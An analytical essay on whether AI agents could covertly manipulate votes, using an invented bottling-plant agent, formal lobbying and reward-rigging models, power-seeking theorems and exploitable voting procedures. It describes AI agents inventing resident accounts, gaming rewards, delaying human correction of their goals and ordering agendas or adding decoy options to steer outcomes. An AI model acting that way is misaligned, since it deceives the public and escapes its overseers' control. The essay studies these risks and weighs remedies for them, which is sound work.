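# Could AI agents manipulate human votes to serve their own goals? The evidence so far and the evidence needed

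## The scenario and the five claims it rests on

AI agents are AI systems that take actions over several steps to reach a goal, with little human direction. Some of the goals people give them depend on a decision by other people, such as an election, a referendum, a council vote or a change of rules. An agent might then try, without being asked, to influence the people who decide or the procedure they use, to get a result that helps it reach its goal. Whether this could happen, and how likely it is, depends on several separate claims that discussions of AI and democracy often conflate.

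### The plant and the town vote

In an invented case, a company runs a bottling plant at the edge of a small town. It puts an agent in charge of production planning and tells it to maximise the plant's output over two years. The agent can place orders, set shifts, write to suppliers and residents, and spend a local advertising budget. Within months the plant runs at full capacity. The field next door has room for a second bottling line, but the company can build there only if the town approves it in a vote in the autumn.

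The agent could report the ceiling to its manager and carry on. It could write a leaflet, under the company's name, that makes the case for expansion. Or it could open a dozen accounts in the town's discussion group under the names of invented residents, tell young parents that the expansion will pay for a playground and pensioners that it will hold down their taxes, and delay the noisiest deliveries until after the vote. Nobody told it to do any of these things or forbade it from doing them.

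*Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) treats agency as a matter of degree. A system is more agentic if its operators specify less about how to reach the goal, if it affects the world more directly, without a human in between, if it acts more as if built for one quantifiable objective, and if it plans further ahead. The bottling agent ranks high on all four. It could turn to politics mostly because the instruction to "maximise output" leaves the method open.

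The instruction differs from the reward, which is the number that training raises. Developers let a model attempt tasks, score the results, and adjust the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. Training therefore selects for behaviour that produces reward, whether or not the agent wants the reward, or anything at all. If the developers trained the agent in simulated factories and scored it by units produced, they favoured whatever behaviour raised the count, including behaviour they never looked at.

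Reward hacking means scoring well on the stated measure while defeating its purpose. A simple example in a bottling plant is filling the bottles halfway. Manipulating the town's vote is harder to spot because the bottles are full and the extra output is real. The agent still defeats an unstated part of the company's purpose, which was to expand if the town agreed.

Winning the vote is an instrumental goal for this agent, something it pursues because it helps with a further goal. Instrumental goals are not sinister in themselves; buying bottle caps is one too. They become a problem when the people affected do not know the further goal. Residents read about playgrounds and taxes, but they do not know about the output target, which is the only reason anyone wrote to them. This hidden target is an ulterior goal.

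### People, side effects and the agent's own choice

The same vote could go wrong without any such agent. The plant's manager might order an AI system to win it by any means that works. Or a social network's ranking software, tuned to hold attention, might tip the result by showing residents the angriest posts about the plant, even though nothing in the software represents the vote. These cases look alike from the polling station, but they need different evidence and remedies.

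Most published warnings concern people who direct AI at voters. *How AI Could Take Over Elections*, an essay by the political scientist Fung and the legal scholar Lessig, appeared in Scientific American after a US Senate hearing in May 2023 and imagines a machine called Clogger. Its only objective is to elect the candidate whose campaign buys it. A language model writes messages for each voter individually, and reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with feedback, makes the messages more likely over time to change that person's vote. Each message can build on the voter's replies to the last. The messages need not be true or about politics. Clogger might send an opponent's likely voters a stream of sports news to bury the political messages they receive, time adverts about incontinence to coincide with the opponent's messaging, or make it look as though a voter's friends and family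 back its candidate. A rival campaign would feel compelled to buy a similar machine.

Clogger resembles the bottling agent in that no human picks the incontinence adverts. But Clogger's buyer chose the goal of winning an election, whereas the bottling company bought a production planner and does not know it is running a campaign. A law requiring campaigns to label their AI messages would therefore do little about the bottling company.

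AI swarms are a more recent worry of the same family. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, a policy article in *Science*, define a malicious swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents with five properties:

- its members keep lasting identities and memories;
- they coordinate towards shared objectives while varying their tone and content;
- they adapt in real time to platforms and to human responses;
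- they need very little human oversight;
- they can work across several platforms.

Older networks of fake accounts relied on repetition and rigid scripts, which made them easier to catch. A swarm could instead make it look as if people on every side of a dispute already agree. The article treats swarms as an emerging threat and calls its accounts of the harm conditional claims. It mostly assumes that human adversaries launch the swarm and set its aims. But one passage suggests that loosely governed groups of agents might abandon the constraints their engineers gave them and settle into new patterns of behaviour, so a campaign that began on human orders could drift away from those orders.

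An AI system could change votes as a side effect, without anyone having a political aim. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a recommender system, the software that picks what a user sees next. If its operators train it to maximise engagement, it may steer users into a lengthy video series that they keep watching because of the hours they have already spent on it. If the series were political commentary, the system could change how people vote even though its goal has nothing to do with who wins.

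Warnings that an agent might choose political means on its own are rarer and shorter. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023) warns that, "as a means to an end," future autonomous systems with undesirable goals could gain people's trust, acquire money, influence key decision-makers, and form coalitions with humans and other AI systems. In the same year, Carroll and colleagues noted that researchers had extensively studied the deliberate use of algorithms to manipulate people, but had done little work on manipulation by AI systems that their designers did not intend.

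Evidence about one of these cases does not necessarily apply to another. If a model persuades voters when researchers instruct it to, that demonstrates a capability (what the model can do when someone asks or trains it to). It is almost no evidence of propensity (what the model tends to do when nobody asks).

### The five claims

For the bottling agent to swing the vote in the service of its own target, all of the following must hold.

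1. Payoff: the agent's goal or reward depends on a collective decision. Here it does, since without the second line there are no more bottles to be had. Had the company capped the target at the plant's present capacity, the vote would be worth nothing to the agent.
2. Discovery: the agent finds that influence pays. It might reason its way there from what its training text contains about campaigns, or earlier training might have rewarded something similar.
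3. Choice: it uses influence unasked, although it could also have waited, or put the matter to its manager.
4. Effect: the influence changes the result. If the town was always going to vote 70 to 30, a dozen invented neighbours make no difference.
5. Persistence: nobody corrects it in time. A company can read its agent's logs and a town can hold a second vote, but a bottling line is hard to undo once it stands.

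When a person directs an AI system to manipulate votes, that person supplies the motive, the idea (discovery) and the decision (choice), so only effect and persistence remain in doubt. The same two claims matter when a ranking algorithm tips a vote by accident. Research on persuasion and on election results therefore bears on every version of the problem. Discovery and choice are specific to the agent scenario, and evidence for them has to come from observing agents in situations where influence would help them achieve their goals.

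The scenario requires all five claims to hold, which makes it less likely than it sounds when told as a story. If each claim had a four-in-five chance of holding, given that the earlier ones held, all five would hold about one time in three. If each had a one-in-five chance, all five would hold about once in 3,000 times. These figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. A small chance in a single town could still matter, because many agents may come to face many votes. Copies of one model also share tendencies, so if one copy would open the false accounts, others in a similar position probably would too, and the failures would cluster.

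### Persuasion and manipulation

The leaflet and the false accounts aim at the same result, but only the false accounts are manipulation in the usual sense. Scholars disagree about how to define manipulation, even between humans. Carroll and colleagues list four characteristics a definition might draw on, without settling the dispute: incentive, intent, covertness and harm.

An AI system has an incentive to manipulate people, roughly, if doing so increases the reward it receives in training. More precisely, the incentive exists if the system's actions can affect its payoff through a human's behaviour. Long horizons give the system more opportunity to manipulate. No recommender can addict a user in one step, and an agent with a two-year target has time to influence a town. But a system may not act on an incentive, for instance because it had too little training or capacity to exploit it.

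Intent distinguishes a planned result from a lucky accident. Carroll and colleagues say a system has intent if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective, and they state that this is not a claim about its mind or moral status. They review a test by Ashton, drawn from criminal law, which requires that the system had alternatives, could observe whether the result occurred, foresaw that its action would cause the result, and stood to benefit. The bottling agent has alternatives, can read the vote count and benefits from a yes vote. Foresight is harder to establish, because investigators often can't directly inspect how a model represents the world.

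Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how the system is trying to change what they do, believe or prefer. It is the main difference between manipulation and open persuasion, in which people generally know that someone is trying to change their mind. A leaflet with the company's logo is persuasion, even if it is one-sided, while the invented neighbours are covert. An honest-looking leaflet is harder to classify if the agent sent it without authorisation, to pursue a target that the leaflet doesn't mention. Residents know that the company wants their vote, but they don't know that the agent asked for it without anyone at the company deciding to. The Scientific American essay gives an example of how open such messages could be, proposing a label that tells voters Clogger sent a message because it predicts the message will raise their chance of voting for its candidate by 0.0002%.

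Covertness is also hard to measure. People may be wrong about how a system works, and asking whether it influenced them may prompt them to say yes.

Harm is the least useful mark of manipulation. One proposal counts an action as harmful if the person would have been better off without it, but applying that test requires knowing how people would have changed anyway. Some influence that bypasses deliberation also looks beneficial. Making organ donation the default registers many more donors, largely because people do not bother to opt out. The expansion might also be good for the town. It is therefore better to treat harm as a separate question and define manipulation of people as covert influence on what they believe or choose, exerted because it serves the influencer. By that definition, the agent with the false accounts manipulates the town even if every resident ends up richer.

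### Where the idea comes from

The argument that an agent with a harmless goal may turn to harmful means is older than today's language models. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to protect themselves, resist changes to their goals and acquire resources. He called these tendencies drives because they "will be present unless explicitly counteracted".

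Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, turned this into the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain intermediate aims because those aims raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. He lists self-preservation, keeping one's final goals intact, better cognition, better technology and more resources, but not winning votes. He also warns that the thesis does not predict the specific actions an agent will take, so a further argument is needed to conclude that agents would rig town votes.

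The bottling case requires a weaker claim than Bostrom's thesis, however. One vote stands between one agent and its target, so it does not matter what agents with other goals would do. Bostrom helps more with the question of discovery, since he expects more intelligent agents to be more likely to recognise such instrumental reasons. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* tested the thesis with decision theory and found a narrower pattern. Even if an agent's basic desires are random, instrumental rationality biases it towards choices that preserve those desires and choices that leave less to chance. A contested vote leaves much of a production plan to chance, but such a bias is far from enough to predict that the planner will campaign.

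*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2015; first version 2014) introduces politics, with a scenario that matches the town vote except in scale. Hibbard imagines a corporation, Omniscience, that supplies everyone with an electronic companion. Its central AI builds a model of who influences whom across society, too complex for any human to follow. The chief executive gives up trying to direct the AI and tells it, "Maximize profits." The AI may then create a public movement against AI regulation and deflect the blame for any resulting harm, without any malice on the executive's part.

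Hibbard argues that any agent whose goals conflict with those of others will seek to control them, and will try to keep the effort secret because people who notice it can resist. He had seen a small version of this control, though not the secrecy, in a program he wrote in 1980 to play the board game Othello. The program improved greatly once he let it count its own available moves minus its opponent's, and people who played it often found that they had only one or two legal moves left. A board game has fixed rules and an opponent who expects a contest, so extending the result to covert politics rests on argument. Hibbard thought a more likely danger was that a small group of people would use AI to gain power over everyone else.

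## Formal models of an agent that gains by steering the people who judge it

A mathematical model covers less ground than a story like Hibbard's scenario, but it is easier to check because its author has to state what the agent can do, what it is rewarded for and how people respond. A few such models contain an agent that can influence the people who set its goals, and one includes lobbying among the agent's possible actions.

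### A car factory that can lobby

In *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function*, Holtman (2020) imagines an agent that runs a car factory. It earns 2 points for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car. After the agent's sixth step, people who have come to worry about global warming use an input terminal to replace this reward function. The agent then loses 2 points for each petrol car but still earns 1 for each electric car.

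In each step the agent can build ten petrol cars or ten electric cars, or it can build nine petrol cars and use the remaining resources to lobby, which delays the people's decision by L steps. Holtman sets L, the agent's lobbying power. The model contains no messages and no voters, so lobbying only delays the decision.

Each step of lobbying means one fewer petrol car, a loss of 2 points. Each step of delay gains 10 points, the difference between ten petrol cars under the old function and ten electric cars under the new one. Ignoring discounting (later points count for slightly less), lobbying increases the agent's total points once L exceeds about 0.2.

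Holtman computed the agent's best possible behaviour over 25 steps, and the results fit this arithmetic. With no lobbying power, the agent never lobbies. At L = 0.2 it lobbies once, and at 0.4 or 0.6 it lobbies in most of the steps before the change. At L = 5 it lobbies only every fifth step, and people never make the change. Its undiscounted total is 492 points, against 310 for an agent that does not try to influence the decision. Judging danger by the number of lobbying actions would therefore rate this agent as safer than the weaker one at L = 0.6.

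Holtman's remedy is a safety layer that adds a balancing term to the score when people change the reward function. The term equals the points the agent could have expected from then on under the old function, minus the points it can expect under the new one. The agent's expected total therefore stays the same when the function changes. The agent gains nothing by delaying the change, and it loses the points for any petrol car it gives up in order to lobby. In the simulation, the agent with this layer never lobbies, whatever the value of L. It builds petrol cars for six steps and electric cars afterwards.

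Holtman also proves that the protected agent always acts as if its current reward function would last forever, a side effect he calls bureaucratic blindness. In one variant, the agent can halt production for a step to install extra machinery for making petrol cars. It does so immediately before the switch to electric cars, then never uses the machinery. Holtman compares the agent to a government agency that keeps paying subsidies under a failed policy until the day the new policy takes effect.

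The agent lobbies again when people can do more than use the terminal. In a second toy world, people who see the factory still building petrol cars three steps after the change conclude that something has broken. They attack the factory and disable the machinery that only petrol cars need. The real agent switches to electric cars, so it never suffers the attack. But the balancing term depends on a forecast of what the agent would have earned had it ignored the change, and in that forecast the attack happens. This lowers the forecast earnings and therefore the compensation, so the agent again gains by postponing the change. The protected agent lobbies when L is from 0.4 to 0.8 but not when L is 1 or more, apparently because at those values the agent in the forecast could hold off the attack by lobbying.

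### The same incentive in round numbers

Suppose, with invented figures, that an agent can earn 10 points from a plant's output in each of 10 steps, but a vote will end production after step 3 unless the agent lobbies. Without lobbying, it collects 30 points. If it lobbies in every step and this uses up c points each time, production runs to the end and it collects 10(10 − c) points. That exceeds 30 whenever c is below 7, so an agent that maximises points would use up to 70% of its output on lobbying.

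Now the designers add 70 points to the score if the vote ends production, which is what the agent loses in the seven missing steps. The agent then collects 30 + 70 = 100 without lobbying and 100 − 10c with it, so lobbying lowers its score whenever c is positive.

| Cost of lobbying per step | Total with lobbying | Total without lobbying | Total without lobbying, after compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
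| 1 | 90 | 30 | 100 |
| 5 | 50 | 30 | 100 |
| 7 | 30 | 30 | 100 |
| 9 | 10 | 30 | 100 |

The compensation has to be exact. If the designers credit only 40 points, the agent collects 70 without lobbying, and it again gains from lobbying that uses fewer than 3 points. This problem occurs in Holtman's second toy world, where the forecast attack makes the compensation too small. If the designers credit 90 points, the agent collects 120 when production ends early, so it would gain by campaigning for closure. Even exact compensation only makes the agent indifferent to whether production ends early. If lobbying uses no points, the agent has no reason either to lobby or to refrain, so compensation gives little protection against a system that can write messages with almost no effort.

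Real lobbying can also fail. If it works half the time and the agent lobbies until production ends, the highest cost per step at which lobbying is worthwhile falls from 7 to about 5.4. If it works one time in ten, that limit is about 1.9. But most votes are single events. An agent that had to lobby only in the three steps before the vote would collect 100 − 3c, and lobbying would be worthwhile up to a cost of about 23 per step, more than twice what the plant produces in a step.

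Compensation also requires designers to know beforehand which decision matters. Designers know about Holtman's terminal because they install it themselves. The bottling company set its output target without thinking about the town vote, so it had no reason to add a term for the vote.

### Learning a goal from people the agent can influence

Designers often let a system learn its reward function from people instead of writing the function themselves. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies an agent that learns its goal while pursuing it. People's answers then determine what the agent is rewarded for, so it can gain by changing those answers.

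The running example is a child who asks a parent which career to follow and adopts whatever goal the parent names. Banking is easy and earns 10 points, while medicine is hard and earns 1. If the child already knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", it asks the mother and so chooses its own goal.

A learning process, in this framework, is a rule that assigns probabilities to reward functions once the agent's whole history of actions and observations is known. Armstrong and colleagues define two properties that such a process should have:

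- It is uninfluenceable if the right reward function depends only on facts about the environment. The agent's actions can reveal those facts but cannot alter what follows from them. In symbols, P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) P(μ | h), where R is a reward function, h a history and μ a possible environment.
- It is unriggable if the reward function the agent can expect to end up with, averaged over the possibilities, is the same whatever the agent does. Otherwise it is riggable.

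If the child knows that its parents agree but not what they will say, asking either one is honest learning, and the process is uninfluenceable. Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable, but an unriggable process can still be manipulated. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is rewarded if its side wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the rewards so that it is rewarded if its side loses. The probability of being rewarded for a white win is one half either way, so the process is unriggable. The agent still gains from the swap, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

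Riggable processes can make an agent accept a guaranteed loss. If the child loses 1 point by asking the mother, the child still asks her and collects 9 points instead of 1, even though asking her is the worse choice for both a future banker and a future doctor. Armstrong and colleagues prove that a process is riggable exactly when some relabelling of its reward functions makes the best policy accept such a loss.

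They also trained agents by trial and error on a grid of twelve squares. When both parents would have said "doctor", the agent learned not to ask them and to go straight for the banker's money. This earned it 4.9 points by its own uncertain estimate but −0.1 by the correct reward function.

A bottling agent that is told to pursue whatever residents want, and that also runs the survey, would be in the child's position. It could ask only the households that favour expansion, or delay the survey, without lying to anyone. Armstrong and colleagues propose defining the goal by what people would have said if nobody had switched the agent on, so that the agent gains nothing by influencing their answers. But they write that a process people can modify while the agent runs will almost certainly be riggable, so a town that wants to keep the right to change its mind can't rely on this remedy alone.

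### Drawing the town vote

Designers can look for such openings before they build a system. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, use causal influence diagrams, which are drawings with one node for the agent's decision, one for its utility (the score it maximises) and one for each variable in between. An arrow means that one thing directly affects another. A diagram of the bottling plant would contain these paths:

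- agent's actions → residents' opinions → vote → second line → output
- agent's actions → shifts and orders → output
- agent's actions → lorry traffic → wear on the road

Everitt and colleagues define an instrumental control incentive by imagining that one variable responds as if the agent had made a different decision, while everything else follows from the decision it actually made. The agent has an incentive to control that variable if this would change the expected utility under every optimal policy. They prove that a diagram allows such an incentive if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through the variable to the utility.

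Residents' opinions, the vote and the second line all lie on a path to output, so all three pass the test. The agent also causes wear on the road, but that wear fails the test because it does not lie on a path to output. The test separates influence that is a means to the agent's goal from influence that is only a side effect. A recommender scored on clicks can have an incentive to change users' opinions, but it has no incentive to control an election unless the result affects clicks. An agent might also influence a vote without changing opinions, by exploiting the voting procedure itself.

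Designers can remove an agent's incentive to influence people by cutting the path from that influence to its score. Everitt and colleagues suggest scoring the recommender on the clicks that a separate model predicts for the user's original opinions, so that changing those opinions doesn't raise the score. Similarly, the bottling company could count only output from the existing line. This would remove the arrow from the second line to the score, so the agent would have no incentive to influence the vote.

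The test finds possible incentives but doesn't measure their strength. The diagram looks the same whether the town is evenly split or 70 to 30 in favour. Holtman ran into this limit when one diagram described both his lobbying agent and his protected agent, because the difference between them is in the numbers. Whoever draws the diagram also has to know which arrows to include, and a company that overlooks the vote will leave it out.

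The same path in the diagram represents both an honest leaflet and a dozen invented neighbours, so the diagram can't distinguish persuasion from manipulation. It is relevant to intent, which Carroll and colleagues discuss as one of the marks of manipulation. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) defines intention in similar diagrams and proves that it shares graphical criteria with these incentives. An agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if the outcome helps it obtain utility.

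### What the power-seeking theorems prove

All these models start from a specified goal. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) instead ask what holds across goals in general. Their agent moves among a finite number of states, always knows which state it is in, and follows an optimal policy, the best possible behaviour for its reward function. They measure a state's power by how well an agent could do from there, averaged over a range of reward functions.

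The proof counts how many ways of assigning rewards favour avoiding shutdown. In the main example, the agent can end up shut down or stay active and settle in one of three other end points. If four different rewards are assigned to these end points in every possible order, shutdown receives the highest reward in only a quarter of the orders. In the rest, an agent that maximises its long-run average reward does better to avoid shutdown. Turner and colleagues proved that at least half of the arrangements favour avoiding shutdown. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, raised the bound to three quarters. They add that in the video game Pac-Man, where staying alive opens up thousands of possible end points, perhaps one reward function in a million makes it best to die at once.

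The general theorem applies when the futures available after one action include a copy of those available after another. The action with more futures is then optimal for at least half of the ways of rearranging any reward function. Turner and colleagues construct a small environment in which the move towards more power is optimal only a third of the time, so the tendency for power to be optimal is not true by definition.

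By analogy, a yes in the town vote leaves the plant free to build or not, while a no removes the option to build. But the theorem treats other people only as part of the environment. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at others' expense. They also write that they do not yet understand formally when power-seeking disempowers anyone else, and that their results do not prove that superintelligent AI would seek power.

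### The critics, and what their objections hit

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher Thorstad (2026) objects that we learn little about any actual agent by counting rearranged reward functions. He uses himself as an example. He values helping an old lady across the street and abhors robbing her. Swapping those values on paper, or adding blackmail and murder to the list until most arrangements favour a crime, does not make it likely that he could have turned out a criminal. Similarly, training does not assign rewards at random. Turner and colleagues accept that designers try to specify good reward functions, but reply that it may be hard to find ones that do not reward harmful power-seeking.

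Thorstad also uses the theorem to argue that it is a poor guide to how real agents would behave. He replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep and which it can never leave. Dreamland offers more futures than staying active does, so the theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it. If real agents would enter, designers have an easy fix for shutdown avoidance. But if they would stay out because they see that Dreamland amounts to shutdown, then counting states does not reliably predict their behaviour.

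According to Thorstad, Gallow is less dismissive of the formal approach, and his own results also suggest that very capable agents may favour keeping their options open. But disempowering people could close options, for instance by leaving the agent fewer others to interact with. Gallow concludes that showing agents to be power-seeking in a troubling sense requires substantive assumptions about what they are like and what goals they have.

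These objections seriously weaken the claim that almost any advanced agent would seek power. They affect the town vote example much less, because it does not rely on that claim. In that example, the agent needs a yes vote to meet its output target, which supplies the assumptions that Gallow asks for. *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals* (Fourie, 2025) describes this kind of dependence using Aristotle's notion of hypothetical necessity: given an end that people impose on a system, certain conditions become necessary for reaching it. The agent's need for a yes vote does not determine how it tries to get one.

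Thorstad's objection that an agent may not pursue everything that would help it is harder to answer. Money would further many of his aims, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people's welfare. An agent could likewise recognise that fake accounts would win the vote and still not open them. The models of Holtman, Armstrong and Everitt exclude this possibility because their agents maximise a score that has no term for honesty.

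Thorstad thinks language models have absorbed much of what such a term would need to cover. He asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. But a refusal in conversation is weak evidence about an agent trained for a long time on a score, and mass murder is an easy case. Thorstad is mainly arguing against the claim that AI would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Manipulating the town vote requires a much smaller lapse, and an agent that firmly refuses to kill people might still be lax about how it campaigns.

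The remaining objection is that trained models differ from optimal policies. Turner and colleagues note that learned policies are rarely optimal and that most real tasks hide part of their state from the agent. In an appendix, they describe an environment where one route leads to two end points that are easy to find. The other route leads to three, but two of those can each be reached only by a single action out of 10 to the power of 10 to the power of 10. The second route offers more power in theory, but an agent that explores at random will almost certainly never find the extra end points, so the first route serves it better in practice.

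*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) extends the theory from optimal to learned policies in one chapter. Thorstad cites a later extension to trained agents by Krakovna and Kramar, though he expects many of his objections to apply to such extensions too. The lobbying models depend less on the agent being optimal. In the illustration, lobbying at a cost of 2 yields 80 points instead of 30, and even an imperfect learner could detect that difference if it tries lobbying at least once.

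### Which of the five claims theory supports

The best-supported claim is that an agent can gain by influencing people if its score depends on a collective decision and its actions can affect that decision. The agent need not be conscious, malicious or superhumanly intelligent. A designer can use a diagram to check whether the score depends on the decision, and can sometimes remove that dependence.

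In these models, an agent will choose to lobby whenever lobbying raises its score, provided that it maximises that score and the score omits honesty and respect for the vote. The mathematics doesn't show how closely a trained language model resembles such an agent.

The models provide little evidence about whether an agent would discover lobbying on its own, because most of them give the agent a complete description of its world, with lobbying listed among its possible actions. Armstrong's grid agents had to learn by trial and error, but they could move in only four directions. A language model has been trained on text about many campaigns, so it doesn't start from random search. Only experiments can show whether it would recognize that it could gain by influencing its judges, and some have already given trained systems a chance to influence the source of their feedback.

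The agent's effect on people is an input to these models. Holtman picks the value of L, and the illustration assumes that lobbying works, so neither gives evidence about how easily real people change their votes.

The theory also gives a reason to worry that the result of a manipulated vote would persist. In Holtman's factory, the agent delays people's decision to change its goal after they notice that they want something else. An agent that gains from a vote can also gain by delaying a second vote that would reverse it, so we can't assume that human oversight is a safeguard beyond the agent's influence.

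## Voting rules that can be exploited without changing anyone's mind

The result of a vote depends on what the voters want and on the procedure that combines their preferences. An agent that can cast a ballot, draft an agenda, propose options or register voters can therefore sometimes change the result without changing any voter's opinion. The agent can often calculate the effect of such a move in advance, whereas the effect of a leaflet depends on how people react.

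### Ballots that misstate preferences

Strategic voting means casting a ballot that misstates one's preferences to get a better result, such as voting for another party because one expects the small party one prefers to lose. Theorists also call this manipulation, but Conitzer and Walsh, in *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting*, use the word purely as a technical term. Unlike manipulating people, strategic voting affects the count without changing other voters' beliefs.

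In the 1970s, Gibbard and Satterthwaite independently proved that hardly any voting rule prevents strategic voting. Their theorem applies to a rule that meets three conditions:

- it always names exactly one winner and leaves nothing to chance;
- it covers at least three options;
- it lets voters rank the options in any order.

Every such rule has at least one of three defects: one fixed voter's favourite always wins, some option can never win, or a voter can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences. Few towns would accept either of the first two, so most have to tolerate strategic voting.

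The theorem doesn't apply to the vote on the bottling plant because residents choose only between yes and no. Under majority rule, a resident who wants the second line can't improve its chances by voting no. But if the town adds a half-size line as a third option, the theorem applies.

Under the Borda count, a voter can get a better result by submitting a false ranking. With three options, each ballot gives 2 points to the option in first place, 1 to the second and 0 to the last. Suppose three voters rank A, B, C and two rank B, C, A. B wins by 7 points to 6. If one of the A-voters instead reports A, C, B, B drops to 6 points and ties with A, and A wins if the rules break ties alphabetically.

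| Ballots | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone sincere | 6 | 7 | 2 | B |
| One A-voter reports A, C, B | 6 | 6 | 3 | A |
| All three A-voters report A, C, B | 6 | 4 | 5 | A |
| All three do so, and both B-voters report C, B, A | 6 | 2 | 7 | C |

The strategy can backfire, as the last row shows. When all three A-voters rank B last, they help C, and the B-voters can then elect C, which the A-voters like least. A strategic voter therefore needs to know roughly how the others will vote.

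The false ballot in the second row arguably improves the result. Three of the five voters prefer A to B, and three prefer A to C, so A is the Condorcet winner, the option that beats every other in a head-to-head vote. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods*, scholars still dispute whether the Condorcet winner should be chosen over the option with the most Borda points. Strategic voting can give a voter more influence over the result, which may be better or worse for the group.

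Borda scoring also matters in AI training. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) uses the same pattern of five rankings, with colours as the options, to criticise reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's comparisons of its answers. An earlier theorem showed that the standard version of this method effectively implements Borda scoring. In principle, people who supply the comparisons could therefore tilt what the model learns by misreporting their preferences in the same way.

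A town can escape the theorem if its voters' preferences follow a simple pattern. Suppose the only issue is the size of the new line, and each resident has a favourite size and likes other sizes less the further they are from it in either direction. If the number of voters is odd, the town can ask each for a favourite size and choose the median, and nobody gains by lying. But as Conitzer and Walsh point out, a town can't make preferences fit this pattern, and rejecting ballots that don't fit only forces people to misreport their preferences. Adding chance to the rule helps little, because Gibbard later proved that a rule involving chance prevents strategic voting only if it amounts to a lottery over rules, each of which either depends on at most one voter's ballot or allows at most two options to win.

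### Choosing the order of votes

The bottling agent has no ballot, but it might draft the papers for a council meeting. Agenda control means deciding which options are put to a vote and in what order. Suppose that three councillors have to choose between a full-size second line (x), a half-size line (y) and no line (z). They rank the options as follows:

- Councillor 1: x over y over z
- Councillor 2: y over z over x
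- Councillor 3: z over x over y

Councillor 3 wants no line and ranks a half-size one last, thinking it would bring the lorries without enough jobs to justify them. Each councillor's preferences are consistent, but the council's majority preferences form a cycle. By two votes to one, it prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. If the council votes on two options and then votes between the winner and the remaining one, the order of the votes decides the result.

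| First vote | Survivor | Second vote | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| y against z | y | y against x | x, the full-size line |
| x against z | z | z against y | y, the half-size line |
| x against y | x | x against z | z, no line |

An agent that needs the full-size line would put y against z first. This order looks natural because the council first decides whether it wants a small extension at all, then whether to go further. Every councillor votes honestly and the papers contain nothing false, but the council ends up with a line that two of its three members like less than having no line at all.

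Councillors can defend themselves by looking ahead. Councillor 2 ranks x, the full-size line, last and can see that y will lose to it in the second vote. If councillor 2 backs z in the first vote instead, z goes through and beats x. However, if all three councillors look ahead and the agent expects this, it can still get x by putting x against z first. Councillor 3 then votes for x, because z would go on to lose to y, and x beats y in the second vote.

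The problem becomes more general when proposals can differ in more than one respect. The council might have to decide both the size of the line and the tax the company pays, so each proposal is a point on a plane. McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, proved that when such a space contains cycles, a chain of majority votes can generally lead from almost any point to almost any other. The chain can even end at a proposal that every voter likes less than some available alternative. The proof requires little more than that voters' preferences vary smoothly and that no two voters have locally identical preferences.

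This seems to give whoever sets the agenda complete power, but Feld, Grofman and Miller (1989), in *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games*, describe conditions that rarely hold in full:

- The setter has to know every voter's preferences.
- Voters have to vote for a proposal even when they like it only slightly more than the alternative.
- Voters have to vote sincerely at each step. If the setter announces the whole agenda in advance and voters look ahead, it can reach only a limited set of outcomes.
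- The status quo must not come last. British and American parliamentary procedure normally puts it last, so any change has to beat it directly.
- The agenda may have to be very long. Moving from a central position to an extreme one can take an impractical number of votes, or proposals that swing wildly back and forth.

Feld and colleagues measure how far a group is from having a clear centre. They draw every line with no more than half of the voters' favourite points on either side, then find the smallest circle that touches all these lines. The smaller the circle, the more steps an agenda setter needs to lead the group away from the centre.

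AI weakens some of these limits more than others. An agent that reads councillors' messages and past votes could estimate their preferences better than most clerks, and it could search long agendas quickly. But neither ability would get it around a rule that the status quo is voted on last. In the example, the full-size line loses to no line by two votes to one, so no order of votes under that rule can make it win. A council can adopt the rule without knowing the agent's goals.

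### Extra options, extra voters and bought votes

Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and colleagues (2008) describe control and bribery as settings in which an external agent tries to influence an election's outcome. These settings fit the bottling agent better than strategic voting does. Control changes the structure of the election, for example by adding or removing candidates or voters, while bribery changes the ballots of existing voters.

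The Borda election above also illustrates control by adding a candidate. If the five voters choose only between A and B, A wins by three votes to two. Adding C makes B the winner by 7 points to 6, although all five voters prefer B to C. An agent with permission to submit proposals could therefore change the result by adding one that has no chance of winning. The proposal need not mention the options the agent cares about, and people reading it would have little reason to be suspicious.

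Adding fake voters can change the result under any reasonable voting rule, including a plain yes-or-no vote. If the council runs an online consultation that counts every account, the agent can use its dozen invented residents to cast a dozen votes without convincing anybody, and each further vote requires only opening another account. If the town instead votes at a polling station with an electoral roll, the invented residents can only try to persuade real ones. Checking identities stops the agent from adding votes this way, however capable it is.

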